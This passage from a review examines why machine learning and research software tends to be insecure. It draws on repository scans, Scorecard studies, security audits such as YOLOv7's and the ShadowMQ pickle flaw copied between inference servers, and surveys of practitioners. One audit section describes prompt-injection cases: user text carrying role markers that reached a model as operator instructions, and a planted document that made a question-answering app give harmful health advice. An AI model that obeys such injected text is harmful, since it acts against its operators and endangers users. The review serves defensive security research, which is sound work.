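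Artifact evaluation is a check on the code or data behind a paper, usually by reviewers who try to run it and award a badge if it works. An opinion article in Communications of the ACM, *Secure Development Tools and Techniques Need More Research*, welcomed its spread at two security conferences, USENIX Security and ACSAC, because usable code helps research ideas reach working developers. Artifact evaluation could also make the resulting software less secure, because a badge makes a prototype easier to adopt even though nobody may have checked whether it can withstand an attack.

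Conference rules on machine learning code, such as the NeurIPS guidelines, are likewise meant mainly to help others reproduce results. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) calls for licences, instructions, lists of required software and careful tests. A repository could have all of these and its software could still load a pickle from anyone who connects. Conferences could also ask for a warning about unsafe network use, a modest requirement of the kind that the earlier worked example supports.

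Universities can also pay people to maintain software, so that those people depend less on publishing papers. Research software engineers write and maintain software for researchers. *The Research Guide* (2026) reports that a small group coined the title at an Oxford workshop in 2012, that the first dedicated workshop drew 56 people a year later, and that the US association alone had thousands of members by 2024. *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026) describes the formal career ladder that Princeton has since built for these engineers. BLAST is some evidence that such posts work, since NCBI's salaried staff maintained it for decades as a service to science and rewrote it when the code became fragile. But a post does not guarantee security work, because the engineer's manager still has to ask for it and may prefer new features.

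### Rewards or organisation?

Researchers could arguably produce better software under the existing rewards by organising the work differently. Sutherland and colleagues studied two groups that did so, one in oceanography and one in radio cosmology, through years of observation and 37 interviews with 29 people. The cosmologists took on the extra work themselves. They reviewed each other's code, and some of their projects had a checklist for tests and tutorials. The oceanographers relied more on specialists, including a laboratory technician who gradually became their software expert.

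How help was organised affected how useful it was. An oceanographer first asked a group of computer scientists to design a database, but found the result overcomplicated and unusable. He then spent a week sitting next to one of their students, learned how to structure his code, and later got a good deal of the in-house expert's time. Both groups told the interviewers that their software had become easier to manage, and several projects stayed active for eight to ten years. Neither group had waited for universities to change their promotion rules. Sutherland and colleagues did not measure the quality or security of the code.

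However, the cosmologists did not apply their standards evenly. One professor explained that they were strictest with software running on the instrument and software on "the critical path to a paper", and looser with quick plots. Errors in the first two kinds could ruin their own results, so they had good reason to prevent them. An open port would not affect their results and would mainly endanger whoever later installed the code. Better organisation helps researchers do carefully what they already have a reason to do, so somebody must first give them a reason to work on security. The oceanographers' solution also depended on a permanent salary for their expert. In the papers that Brown and colleagues examined, the typical team had about five authors, only one of whom had contributed code. If that author is a student, a tick-box for security will not help much after they graduate.

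## Measurements of code quality and security in research repositories

If researchers get academic credit for papers but not for maintaining code, published research code should show signs of neglect. Several groups have looked for these signs by using programs to count missing files, risky function calls and weak security settings in thousands of public repositories. This method covers far more code than interviews or case histories could. But the counts don't show why developers wrote the code as they did, so they can rarely distinguish between the four explanations.

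### What researchers publish with their papers

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that on average only 19.5% of papers at leading machine learning conferences in 2024 came with code. Studies of public repositories therefore cover only the minority of researchers who chose to share their code, which is probably tidier than the rest because they expected strangers to read it.

Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined the repositories linked from 2024 papers at ICML (1,008 repositories), ICLR (898) and NeurIPS (1,568). For ICML, they also examined repositories from papers going back to 2014. Their program searched the top level of each repository for files and folders with standard names, such as "LICENSE" or "tests".

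| What the repository contained | Share at ICML 2024 | Trend since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| README (introductory notes) | 95% | Rising |
| Licence | About 50% | Flat |
| List of required software | 39% | Small rise in 2020 |
| Files that make the code installable as a package | About 25% | Flat |

Few repositories ran tests automatically, and Wolter and Veeramacheneni concluded that the field works largely without automated testing. A high share of repositories had READMEs, but that is weak evidence of the READMEs' quality. In 2019, Zhang found that 12% of AI paper repositories had fewer than five lines of README.

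Wolter and Veeramacheneni were interested in reproducibility, but the same gaps make security work harder. Without a list of required software and its versions, an operator can't easily check whether any of it has a known vulnerability. If the code isn't packaged, people copy it into their own projects, and somebody has to fix any flaw in each copy separately. Without tests, a maintainer who patches a flaw can't quickly tell whether the patch broke something else.

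The missing licences, by contrast, may keep some neglected code out of products. GitHub's terms let anyone view an unlicensed project and copy it within the site, but they do not allow other uses. A careful company would therefore not build on the roughly half of these repositories that have no licence, though less careful companies may not check.

This trend is uncertain because the program checked every repository as it stood in 2025. Repositories from 2016 papers had nine years to gain a licence, while those from 2024 papers had about one, so a flat line could hide some improvement in newly released code. The sample for the early years is also very small, with only 12 repositories for 2014. In addition, the program collected every GitHub link in a paper, so some repositories probably belong to other people whose tools the authors used, and these are likely to be better maintained than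 the authors' own code.

Since 2020, NeurIPS has advised authors who release code to include a licence and a list of required software. Such lists became slightly more common in ICML repositories from that year. In 2024, however, NeurIPS had the smallest share of repositories with a licence among the three conferences, and its repositories were no more likely to include a software list than those of the other two. Producing the list takes a single command, so effort is little reason to omit it. Unenforced advice seems to have little effect, but a requirement might still work.

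Wolter and Veeramacheneni also present the opposing view that engineering discipline is bureaucracy that slows research down. On this view, tests that train a neural network are slow and expensive, and their results vary from run to run, so a correct result is hard to define. Research groups also compete, and a group that skips testing, packaging and documentation finishes sooner and publishes first, which gives it "a competitive advantage".

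They accept that this is probably true of small, short projects, but reply that a group usually works in one direction for years, so reliable code will save it time later and let new members reproduce what earlier ones did. This is a good argument for a professor who runs a lab for twenty years, but a weaker one for a student who leaves after two papers, because somebody else gets the savings. It is weaker still for security, where most of the benefit goes to people outside the lab.

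### Code quality and competition results

If tidy code produced better models, competition would reward it. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) tested this link using 265,363 notebooks (documents that mix code with notes and results) submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. The study checked each notebook with two static analysis tools. Pylint looked for general faults in Python code, such as unused variables and overcomplicated functions. SonarQube applied 34 data science rules, such as requiring a fixed starting point for random numbers so that others can repeat the result.

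Contests use different scoring systems, so Mignard and colleagues converted each score to

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the notebook's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its contest. A z of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average entry. They then kept only the best notebook per team and contest, which left 45,443, and calculated rank correlations between z and the number of faults per line. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

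For general Python faults, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.05. For faults in data science practice it was −0.13, so notebooks with fewer of these faults tended to score slightly better. This relation was strongest in research contests, at −0.19. These effects are small, and a correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. Better competitors may also have better habits, although the relation held among both experts and non-experts.

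People who had done well in earlier contests made fewer data science errors than others but somewhat more general Python errors. They seem to have learned only the habits that go with a good score. Security has even less to do with the score than general tidiness does, since a notebook gets the same result whether or not it loads a pickle from an untrusted source.

Mignard and colleagues conclude that tidy code doesn't lower performance, so people might as well write it from the start. However, they measured scores, not the time spent tidying. A competitor who spends an evening cleaning up code can't spend it trying another model, and the finished notebook doesn't show how much that model might have improved the score.

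About 51,000 of the notebooks in the study were submitted after their contest had closed, when entrants were no longer rushed. They had almost the same density of faults as those submitted before the deadline. This is evidence against time pressure as the main cause of untidy code, but only weak evidence, since late entrants often start from notebooks that others wrote in a rush. The result fits better with a lack of reward as the cause, because the contests don't reward tidy code before or after the deadline.

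Popularity does not help people choose better code on Kaggle either. The correlation between a notebook's upvotes and its Pylint score was 0.015. Anderson's used car argument depends on buyers being unable to judge quality, and Kaggle's users seem to be in that position even though they can read all the code.

### Scans for insecure code

The best-known scan for security problems also used Kaggle. In 2023, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, scanned about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run on the site between April 2020 and August 2023. One tool searched for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and checked whether they still worked. It found more than 140 active ones, for services including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. That is roughly one for every 25,000 files, although many of the files are successive versions of the same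 notebook. Anyone who finds an active key in a public file can use it. NVIDIA reported the keys to Kaggle, which took steps to limit the damage.

Unsafe deserialization was the most common risk NVIDIA found in Kaggle notebooks. Users imported pickle directly almost 5,000 times and loaded pickled data through other libraries in more than 45,000 other places. They imported ONNX, a safer format for models, nine times. NVIDIA found no case in which a user loaded a pickled file from a source an attacker could easily take over, and Kaggle runs each notebook in a temporary environment isolated from the user's own machine. Most of these pickles were therefore harmless where they ran, but loading files the same way elsewhere could be dangerous.

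NVIDIA suggested that researchers care most about quick experiments and don't see themselves as targets, because they usually aren't running live services. This is plausible, but the scan can't confirm it. A researcher who has never heard of the problem with pickle writes the same line of code as one who knows about it but is in a hurry, or one who has correctly decided that the file is safe. NVIDIA pointed out that warnings about pickle are easy to find, but Kaggle's users may not have read them.

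The same team also examined over 300 highly ranked machine learning repositories on GitHub, where it expected more production code. It again found hard-coded credentials and the full range of other problems. This smaller check is more relevant to infrastructure than the Kaggle scan, but NVIDIA published no rates for it, so it doesn't show whether the problems were rarer in the GitHub repositories.

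In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues used Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python security, to scan 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning (training a model on examples with known answers). All the projects had at least ten contributors and five commits a month, so they were more active than most research code. After removing false alarms by hand, Bhuiyan and colleagues counted 3,964 weaknesses. A third were calls to "potentially dangerous" functions, a category that includes loading a pickle.

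The total is probably too high, because Bhuiyan and colleagues counted every call to a dangerous function, whether or not the developer had used it unsafely, and counted each hard-coded password under two categories. Some of their examples look harmless. One "password" is the marker that language models use for an unknown word, which Bandit apparently flagged because the variable's name contained "token". Another example, listed as using a random number generator too weak for cryptography, is a line of code that picks colours.

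In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) measured how much such warnings overstate the risk. They scanned the code behind 1,388 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at the four leading computer security conferences and got 132,431 warnings. They then picked five examples of each of the 50 most widespread warning types, each from a different paper, and checked whether an attacker could exploit them.

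Of these 250 warnings, 138 were false alarms. Another 102 flagged code that was unsafe in principle but that no outsider seemed able to reach. Only 10 (4%) were plausible risks if someone reused the code. The sample gives rare and common warnings equal weight, so 4% is not an estimate for all 132,431 warnings, but it shows that a raw count is a poor measure of exploitability.

Two of the examined programs saved results as pickles to avoid repeating slow calculations. The first was a tool for checking specifications, which research groups often share as test sets. It stored its results in a file next to the specification, together with a checksum (a short code calculated from the specification) to detect changes. On the next run it loaded the pickle before comparing the checksum, so anyone who published a specification with a malicious results file beside it could run commands on the machine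 of whoever used it. The second program contained the same unsafe function, and a scanner gives it the same warning, but in normal use it only wrote the file and never read it back.

Unsafe deserialization was the most widespread type of warning in the study by Rani and Rossow, appearing in 611 of the 1,388 sets of code (44%). The code came from security researchers, many of whom must know that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so expertise alone evidently doesn't prevent the problem. But most of the warnings that Rani and Rossow checked were harmless in context, so some of the researchers may have judged correctly that their own use was safe. That supports the fourth explanation, in which code becomes dangerous only when somebody moves it to a new setting. People had copied 71% of the GitHub repositories in the collection at least once, so there is opportunity for this to happen.

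Later scans have examined the custom code that comes with some AI models and runs on the user's computer when the model is loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (2026) covers about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms. The person who wrote the code and the person who runs it are usually strangers, so the isolation that made Kaggle's pickles harmless can't be assumed.

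### Research software and other open source

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, offers a tool called Scorecard that assesses whether a project could deal with a flaw, which a scan for flaws does not measure. It runs 18 checks on a repository, such as whether a second person reviews changes and whether the project has a security policy. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is an average weighted towards the more serious risks.

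In *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, Hegewald and Beyer (2025) ran Scorecard on 3,248 research repositories from all disciplines. Most came from the Journal of Open Source Software, which expects each submission to represent at least three months' work, so the sample is of above-average quality for research software. The mean score was 3.5, half the 7 that OpenSSF recommends.

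Scores varied widely between checks. Nearly all the repositories avoided the dangerous automation settings that Scorecard looks for, and 63% had no known unfixed vulnerabilities in their own code or their dependencies. But the average score for having a security policy was 0.27 out of 10, so most of these projects have none. Around 63% scored zero for code review, and 70% scored zero for protecting the main copy of the code against unreviewed or destructive changes.

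Some of these low scores reflect the size of the team more than its attitude. A student who is the only programmer on a project has nobody to review the code, however careful the student is. A security policy, though, takes only a few minutes to write. Hegewald and Beyer suggest that developers may lack awareness, knowledge or resources, and call these causes speculative. Yet they conclude that the results point to a lack of knowledge. The scores don't support that conclusion, since a project would score the same if its developer knew about security policies but didn't write one because it earned no credit.

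Research software appears to do worse than open source in general. Hegewald and Beyer cite averages of 4.79 for PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and 4.82 for npm, its JavaScript counterpart. There are three reasons not to subtract one number from the other.

Scorecard has become stricter since the PyPI and npm measurements. Its check for known vulnerabilities used to cover only a project's own code and now covers its dependencies too, so an unchanged project could lose points. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) notes that Scorecard's public data cover mainly popular packages and those that somebody asked to include, so a baseline that draws on them will score higher than the typical package. The groups being compared also overlap, because a good deal of research software is on PyPI.

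*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by scoring both groups in one study. It compared 5,937 research repositories with 2,575 from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects.

| Repositories | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research software | 3.5 (mean) | Hegewald and Beyer |
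| PyPI packages, older version of Scorecard | 4.79 (mean) | Hegewald and Beyer |
| npm packages, older version of Scorecard | 4.82 (mean) | Hegewald and Beyer |
| Apache projects | 3.9 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |
| Research software, all | 2.9 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |
| – run by a community or foundation | 3.6 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |
| – run by a research group or lab | 3.1 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |
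| – run by a company | 3.0 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |
| – run by an institution | 2.8 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |
| – run by one person | 2.7 (median) | Kalu and colleagues |

The one-point gap between research software and Apache projects is better evidence than the comparison with PyPI and npm. But Apache projects have more support than most open source, so the gap between research software and ordinary open source is probably smaller. Low scores are normal, since even Apache's median is far below the recommended 7.

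Research software run by companies scored about the same as research software from university labs (3.0 against 3.1). If academic credit were the main problem, the company projects should have scored clearly higher. This is only weak evidence against the academic explanation, because the company group is small and a language model assigned the labels from each project's README. Research projects run by a community or foundation scored close to Apache's level. Shared rules and more reviewers may have improved these projects, or foundations may accept projects that were already well run.

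Kalu and colleagues also explain that results differ between studies because researchers identify research software in different ways. Some use links from papers, while others use grants or the wording of a README, and each method selects a different set of projects. This may partly explain why the median reported by Kalu and colleagues is lower than Hegewald and Beyer's mean.

Research projects don't seem unusually likely to be abandoned. Among Hegewald and Beyer's repositories, 63.5% scored zero for recent maintenance. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites 75.9% for PyPI packages. The samples again differ in timing and selection, but those differences would have to be large to hide a higher rate of abandonment in research software. Researchers do lose interest in their software after publication, as the system of academic credit would predict, but hobbyists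 and companies lose interest in theirs too.

### Machine learning code and other code

Hegewald and Beyer's repositories come from every discipline, so they do not show whether machine learning code is worse than other code. Comparisons of code quality have mixed results. Mignard and colleagues describe a study by Jebnoun and others that found no significant difference between 59 deep learning systems and 59 traditional ones in ten common signs of poor design. Siddik and Bezemer checked 246,599 Kaggle notebooks and found that the code in those without machine learning was only slightly better.

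*Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (Agh, Cimendag and Wagner, 2026) cites two less favourable results. Simmons and others compared 1,048 data science projects with 1,099 other projects and found that data scientists wrote more functions with too many inputs and variables. They suggested that the usual limits may not suit mathematical code, where a formula can have many terms. The other study looked at 24 reinforcement learning projects and found more signs of poor design than in traditional software.

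These results suggest that machine learning code is much like other open-source code, and at most somewhat untidier. None of the four comparisons counted security flaws, and untidy code is not necessarily insecure. Tidier code would not have made vLLM's pickle flaw any less serious. If machine learning software is less secure than other software in use, the reason may have more to do with its tasks, loading large files from strangers and passing messages between many machines, than with how well it is written.

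The averages also give little information about the few projects that reach production. Popularity roughly indicates which ones these are, but a company can depend on an obscure repository without leaving any public trace. The evidence is mixed on whether projects improve as they grow. Bhuiyan and colleagues found 0.85 weaknesses per 1,000 lines in projects from GitHub and 1.43 in those from ModelZoo, a collection of code for ready-made models. The GitHub projects averaged about 3,700 commits each and the ModelZoo projects about 110, so the more developed code had fewer warnings per line.

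Agh and colleagues, however, found no such pattern for general code quality in 279 active machine learning projects, half of which had 53 or more contributors. The density of general faults was unrelated to a project's size, age, number of contributors or use of automated testing and release tools. The findings may differ because people change how they work on a growing project before they change its old code. New maintainers can add a security policy or require reviews in a day, while rewriting old code takes months and may break things for existing users. vLLM's maintainers, for example, adopted a security policy but left messages between machines insecure by default.

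## Security audits and a flaw copied between projects

Security auditors look for exploitable flaws by reading the code, checking who controls each input and testing whether an attack would work. This is slow, so they examine few projects and tend to choose popular ones. Their results therefore describe the sort of software that organisations depend on, which is only a small part of what the repository scans cover.

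### An audit of 25 popular projects

In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics began an audit of 25 open-source AI projects, funded by Alpha-Omega, which supports security work on open-source software. They chose projects for their popularity, their activity on GitHub and their relevance to people building on language models. The projects ranged from 1,900 GitHub stars to 172,000 for AutoGPT, and included Ray, the model-running program llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The auditors did not coordinate with the maintainers, so nobody could fix problems beforehand.

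They first looked at how each project worked.

| Finding | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ran no static analysis for security | 19 |
| Ran static analysis on every change | 1 |
| Had no security policy | 16 |
| Had no automatic tool for updating dependencies | 14 |
| Had dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Had 100 or more such dependencies | 5 |
| Consistently met the auditors' standard for reviewing changes | 0 |
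| Verified the origin or integrity of downloaded data | 0 |

The standard for reviewing changes was strict, requiring approval from two maintainers who had written none of the change. A project with one or two maintainers cannot meet it. But the auditors also found that projects often merged changes with no review. For a few projects, the dependency figures overstate the risk, because most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users would probably update before deploying anything.

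Of the 25 projects, 21 were active, so abandonment does not explain these results. Lack of time cannot fully explain them either, because the auditors thought that projects could adopt the missing practices without slowing down much. Yet the auditors also blamed the rapid pace of AI development for the state of the software. These statements could both be true if developers in a hurry do not think about security, but the auditors did not compare fast-growing projects with slower ones.

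Popular AI projects still seem to do better than research software in general. Nine of the 25 had a security policy, but almost none of the research repositories that Hegewald and Beyer scored had one. Popular projects may attract people who ask for a policy, or well-run projects may be more likely to become popular.

The auditors then checked each project's record of vulnerabilities and found that 13 projects had received at least one CVE in the previous two years. The other 12 had none, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security work on them. Having no CVEs may only mean that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities, so counting CVEs is a poor way to compare academic and commercial projects. Almost all the earlier vulnerabilities were of types that also occur in ordinary software.

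Finally, the auditors spent four hours reading each project's code, mainly looking for flaws specific to language models. They found ten, or one for every ten hours of reading. One application joined users' messages and the operator's instructions into a single text, with markers to show where each began and ended. It did not remove these markers from what users typed, so an attacker could write a message that reached the model as an instruction from the operator.

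Two other flaws arose because applications downloaded data without checking whether someone had replaced it, although software distributors have long used checksums and digital signatures for this. Another of the ten flaws was in an application that answers questions about uploaded documents. The auditors planted a document that led the model to give harmful health advice. They acknowledged that no existing method reliably prevents this, so the flaw is weak evidence about whether the developers were careless.

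The auditors also added fuzzing (automatically testing a program with many unusual inputs) to one project that had never used it. The fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. Only two of the 25 projects had any fuzz tests of their own, and neither ran them continuously. Evidently, anyone with a reason to look could have easily found many of the flaws.

The list mixes academic, hobby and company projects, and the auditors did not attach their findings to particular ones, so the groups can't be compared directly. However, eight of the 25 projects belong to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and develops AI software. Only six of the 25 ran any static analysis, so at least two of Hugging Face's ran none. None of its eight consistently met the review standard. One of them is Safetensors, a file format that stores models without pickle's ability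 to run code. The company clearly had people who understood that risk, but their expertise did not ensure good practice in all its projects.

### YOLOv7

YOLOv7 is a program that finds and labels objects in images and video in real time. Academia Sinica, a research institution in Taiwan, developed it to accompany a paper. In May and June 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits spent four engineer-weeks on it, two working out who might attack the software and how, and two reading the code. Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report 12 findings in *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*, of which five were high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. All five high-severity findings could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

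One of the five concerns the configuration file that describes a model. The file lists the neural network's layers in order, with details such as their size. To find the Python code that builds each layer, the program passes the layer's name to eval, a built-in function that runs any text as Python code. If somebody has replaced a name with a command, eval runs the command as soon as the user starts training. Looking up each name in a fixed list of permitted layers would prevent this.

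Users often download configuration files from other people's websites. These files are plain text, so a careful user could open one and notice a strange entry. But a trained model file can contain the same configuration, which YOLOv7 also passes to eval. A malicious entry is much harder to spot in a model file.

Crighton and colleagues rated 11 of the 12 findings difficult to exploit. To exploit the configuration flaw, an attacker has to get a malicious file to the victim, which is unlikely in a lab where researchers write their own configuration files. The danger is much greater if a company runs YOLOv7 as an online service and lets customers supply these files, because any customer could then take over its servers. This fits the explanation that code becomes dangerous when people use it outside its original setting.

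Haste explains other findings less well. The reviewers considered many of the dangerous function calls unnecessary. For example, YOLOv7 runs the version control program git by giving the operating system a line of text, into which an attacker might insert a second command. Passing the command as a list of separate words would prevent this and take about as long to write. The developers may not have known that the list was safer, or may have had no reason to care.

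The repository also contained code for deploying YOLOv7 on Triton, an inference server, so somebody working on it expected live use. The reviewers found that malformed images could make this code divide by zero and stop. The developers had tested the model's accuracy, but the project had no automated tests of its code. Academic credit would encourage testing accuracy over testing code, because the paper reports accuracy. However, the reviewers did not trace who wrote each function, and some of the flawed code may have come from elsewhere.

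Trail of Bits says in its public summary, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, that academic prototypes are not meant to be production-ready and that its review is not a criticism of the developers. The firm argues that production systems have adopted such prototypes anyway, citing the company Roboflow's promotion of YOLOv7 and the roughly 3,500 copies people had made of the repository. Both facts show considerable interest in YOLOv7, but neither proves that a company was running the code where strangers could attack it.

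The disclaimer implies that whoever puts a prototype into production should check it first. This seems fair, since the adopter earns the money and knows how it will use the software. But the review took four weeks of expert work, and every adopter would have to repeat it, whereas the original developers could fix a flaw once for everybody. A warning in the repository would be a compromise that takes little effort, and the reviewers recommended one about untrusted training data and video streams.

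Trail of Bits wrote to the maintainers on 24 May 2023, before the review began, and invited them to take part. It wrote again in June and twice in July, the last time giving a planned publication date of 21 August. Nobody replied. On 15 November it published its summary, listed the problems in the project's public repository and proposed a rewrite of the configuration code. None of the problems had been fixed by then, and Trail of Bits gives no later status.

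The researchers' silence is not strong evidence of an academic motive. It would be expected if they had received most of their credit when the paper came out, but they may also have been too busy or have missed the messages. Maintainers of software with far more commercial users have ignored similar reports.

### How ShadowMQ spread

An inference server often consists of several programs on several machines that constantly exchange messages. Many developers use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it into a Python object, although nothing in the function's name indicates that it unpickles anything.

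In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, found that Meta's Llama Stack used recv_pyobj on messages from the network without checking who sent them. An attacker who could reach the server could therefore run commands on it.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other inference servers: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. It published all the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. Some developers had copied the code from other projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the note "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

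Oligo does not document copying for the other projects. The Hacker News describes Meta's flaw as the root cause, but that seems to reflect the order in which Oligo found the flaws. There is no evidence that anyone copied Llama Stack, and developers could have chosen the same convenient function independently. The six cases therefore represent at most four separate decisions to write the unsafe code.

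Copying spreads flaws easily because developers can copy code without learning the conditions under which it is safe. A developer who borrows vLLM's messaging code can measure its speed immediately, but may not learn from the file that the code is safe only on a private network. vLLM's maintainers eventually added a warning to their security guide, but someone who copied a single file may never read it.

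The usual security tools also help less with copied code. An automatic updater, which 11 of the 25 audited projects used, tracks only the packages that a program installs by name, not pasted files. A scanner that searches for direct calls to pickle can miss this flaw too, because the call is inside ZeroMQ's library. Copies are easier to find when they carry a note such as "Adapted from vLLM", because anyone who finds a flaw in the original can search for the phrase and warn the projects that copied it.

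Oligo reported the flaws to the projects, with mixed results.

| Server | Developed by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project from Berkeley | Left the flaw in the old engine and made a new engine the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a check that the sender has a secret key, in version 0.18.2 |
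| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | No patch by November 2025 |

Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but The Hacker News describes it as not fixed. The developers had declined to repair the old engine, so operators who turned it back on in a multi-machine set-up remained exposed.

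Oligo also calls the vLLM flaw critical, a rating that starts at 9.0 out of 10, but the flaw's severity score is 8.0, which counts as high. The flaw in Llama Stack has two scores, 6.3 and 9.3. Such differences are common because a score depends on who the assessor thinks can reach the software. To exploit the vLLM flaw, an attacker first had to get access to the operator's network, which is much harder than sending a message to an open port. Nearly identical code can therefore carry quite different risks, and a company that sells protection has some reason to emphasise the worst case.

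Its best evidence that the risk was real is a search of the public internet, which found thousands of open ZeroMQ connections, some of which clearly belonged to live inference servers. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, and an open connection is not necessarily vulnerable. The search shows that operators leave these connections exposed, but not how many inference servers an attacker could have taken over.

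### SGLang after the warning

SGLang's later history is better evidence of motive than the original flaw, because by then its maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis of the problem. The project also listed xAI, LinkedIn and several large cloud companies among its users. What the project did next is therefore hard to explain by ignorance of the flaw or by unexpected commercial use.

On 5 November 2025, six months after vLLM's flaw received its CVE, SGLang's developers added a module for generating images and other media. The module unpickled messages from the network. On 4 February 2026, Orca Security, another security vendor, reported this flaw and a similar one elsewhere in SGLang. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and developers coordinate over vulnerabilities, then contacted the maintainers directly, got no answer, and wrote a proposed patch itself.

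CERT/CC made these flaws public on 12 March. According to its notice, last updated in April, version 0.5.10 addresses them. The maintainers evidently could fix such problems, and publication may have prompted them to, as it tends to with software vendors.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published in May, describes another case of unsafe unpickling, in the media module's scheduler, which accepted connections from any network by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the same problem in a backup system for large models. In both cases, CERT/CC got no reply from the maintainers, and no patch was available when it published.

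On 30 July, CERT/CC published another notice, listing six more vulnerabilities. One let attackers bypass a filter that SGLang's developers had added to make pickle safer. The filter blocked a list of functions known to be dangerous, but attackers could use others that were missing from the list. A format that holds only data avoids this problem because it cannot call functions. SGLang's developers had begun moving to msgpack, as Modular's had a year earlier, but on 30 July pickle was still the default and no patches were available for the six vulnerabilities.

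Many of these flaws affect only operators who turned on an optional feature, and all the network attacks require the attacker to be able to reach the server. Running SGLang behind a firewall is therefore much safer. SGLang's maintainers may have decided that this was good enough while they rewrote the messaging code, as vLLM's developers argued for their old engine. Unlike vLLM's developers, they did not explain themselves to CERT/CC.

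The pattern fits a project that puts new features ahead of security. SGLang was releasing new modules while known problems in the old ones were still open, and it competes with vLLM for the same users. But the person who wrote the image module may never have seen Oligo's report, and may have copied the messaging code from another part of SGLang in good faith. In that case, the maintainers knew about the danger but either did not tell contributors or did not check new code for it. A rule that rejected any new use of pickle on network messages would have caught the flaw in either case.

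### Companies and academics

The pursuit of academic credit is not the only cause of insecure machine learning software, since Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and Microsoft all released code with the ShadowMQ flaw. Meta and NVIDIA are the clearest evidence of this. Modular's developers took the code from two open-source projects, one of which began at a university, so their case shows more about how little a company checks the code it borrows than about how it writes its own. Microsoft's project, Sarathi-Serve, is weaker evidence because it is a research framework, and corporate researchers also want publications.

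The cases can't show whether companies make the mistake less often than academics. Oligo searched for a particular pattern and reported where it found it, but did not say how many inference servers it examined without finding the flaw, so there is no rate to compare.

Companies and academics differed more in how they responded, though the response seems to have depended more on what the software was for than on who employed its developers. Meta, NVIDIA and Modular all changed their code, while Microsoft, which has plenty of security engineers, had left its research prototype Sarathi-Serve unpatched when Oligo published its findings. A company loses customers if its product is insecure, but it loses little if a research prototype is. Leaving a prototype unpatched may even be sensible if nobody runs it on an open network, but other developers can copy its code into a server that is exposed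 to one.

Oligo argues that developers copy vulnerable code because the open-source AI community prizes performance, encourages borrowing and rarely documents the danger of functions like recv_pyobj, not because they are careless. This view combines the explanations based on speed and expertise. Oligo based it on reading code and dealing with maintainers, and it reports no interviews about why developers chose the function.

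The quick repairs give some support to the expertise explanation. Meta and Modular patched the flaw soon after Oligo told them about it, which suggests that they had not knowingly accepted the risk, although fear of bad publicity would also have hurried them. At YOLOv7 and SGLang, telling the maintainers was not enough. Reporting a flaw seems to help most where somebody already has a product to protect and time to fix it.

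## Interviews and surveys of machine learning practitioners

Source code rarely shows what its developers knew, so several research groups have asked people who build machine learning systems what they know about security and what stops them from working on it. Their answers need some caution, because people find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit they know little about security. Most of these studies also cover adversarial machine learning more than flaws in the software around the model.

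### The newest surveys

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni message board. Ten had worked with machine learning and seven had studied security. Five had come across a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. To protect their models, some respondents said, companies should hire security experts. Another common suggestion was to train the machine learning engineers.

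Kakkad and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that people with a security education are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, and that engineers therefore need more security education. Of the seven people who had studied security, one called it extremely relevant to machine learning and six called it moderately relevant. Of the five who had not, three called it extremely relevant. If there is a difference, those who had not studied security seem to consider it more relevant.

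The statistical test also has an error. A p-value is the probability of getting answers at least as unlikely as the actual ones if education made no difference. Kakkad and colleagues calculated only the probability of the exact answers they got, which is 0.035. Adding the probabilities of the other combinations that are no more likely gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For education in privacy they report 0.001, but the correct figure is about 0.73. With 12 participants, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

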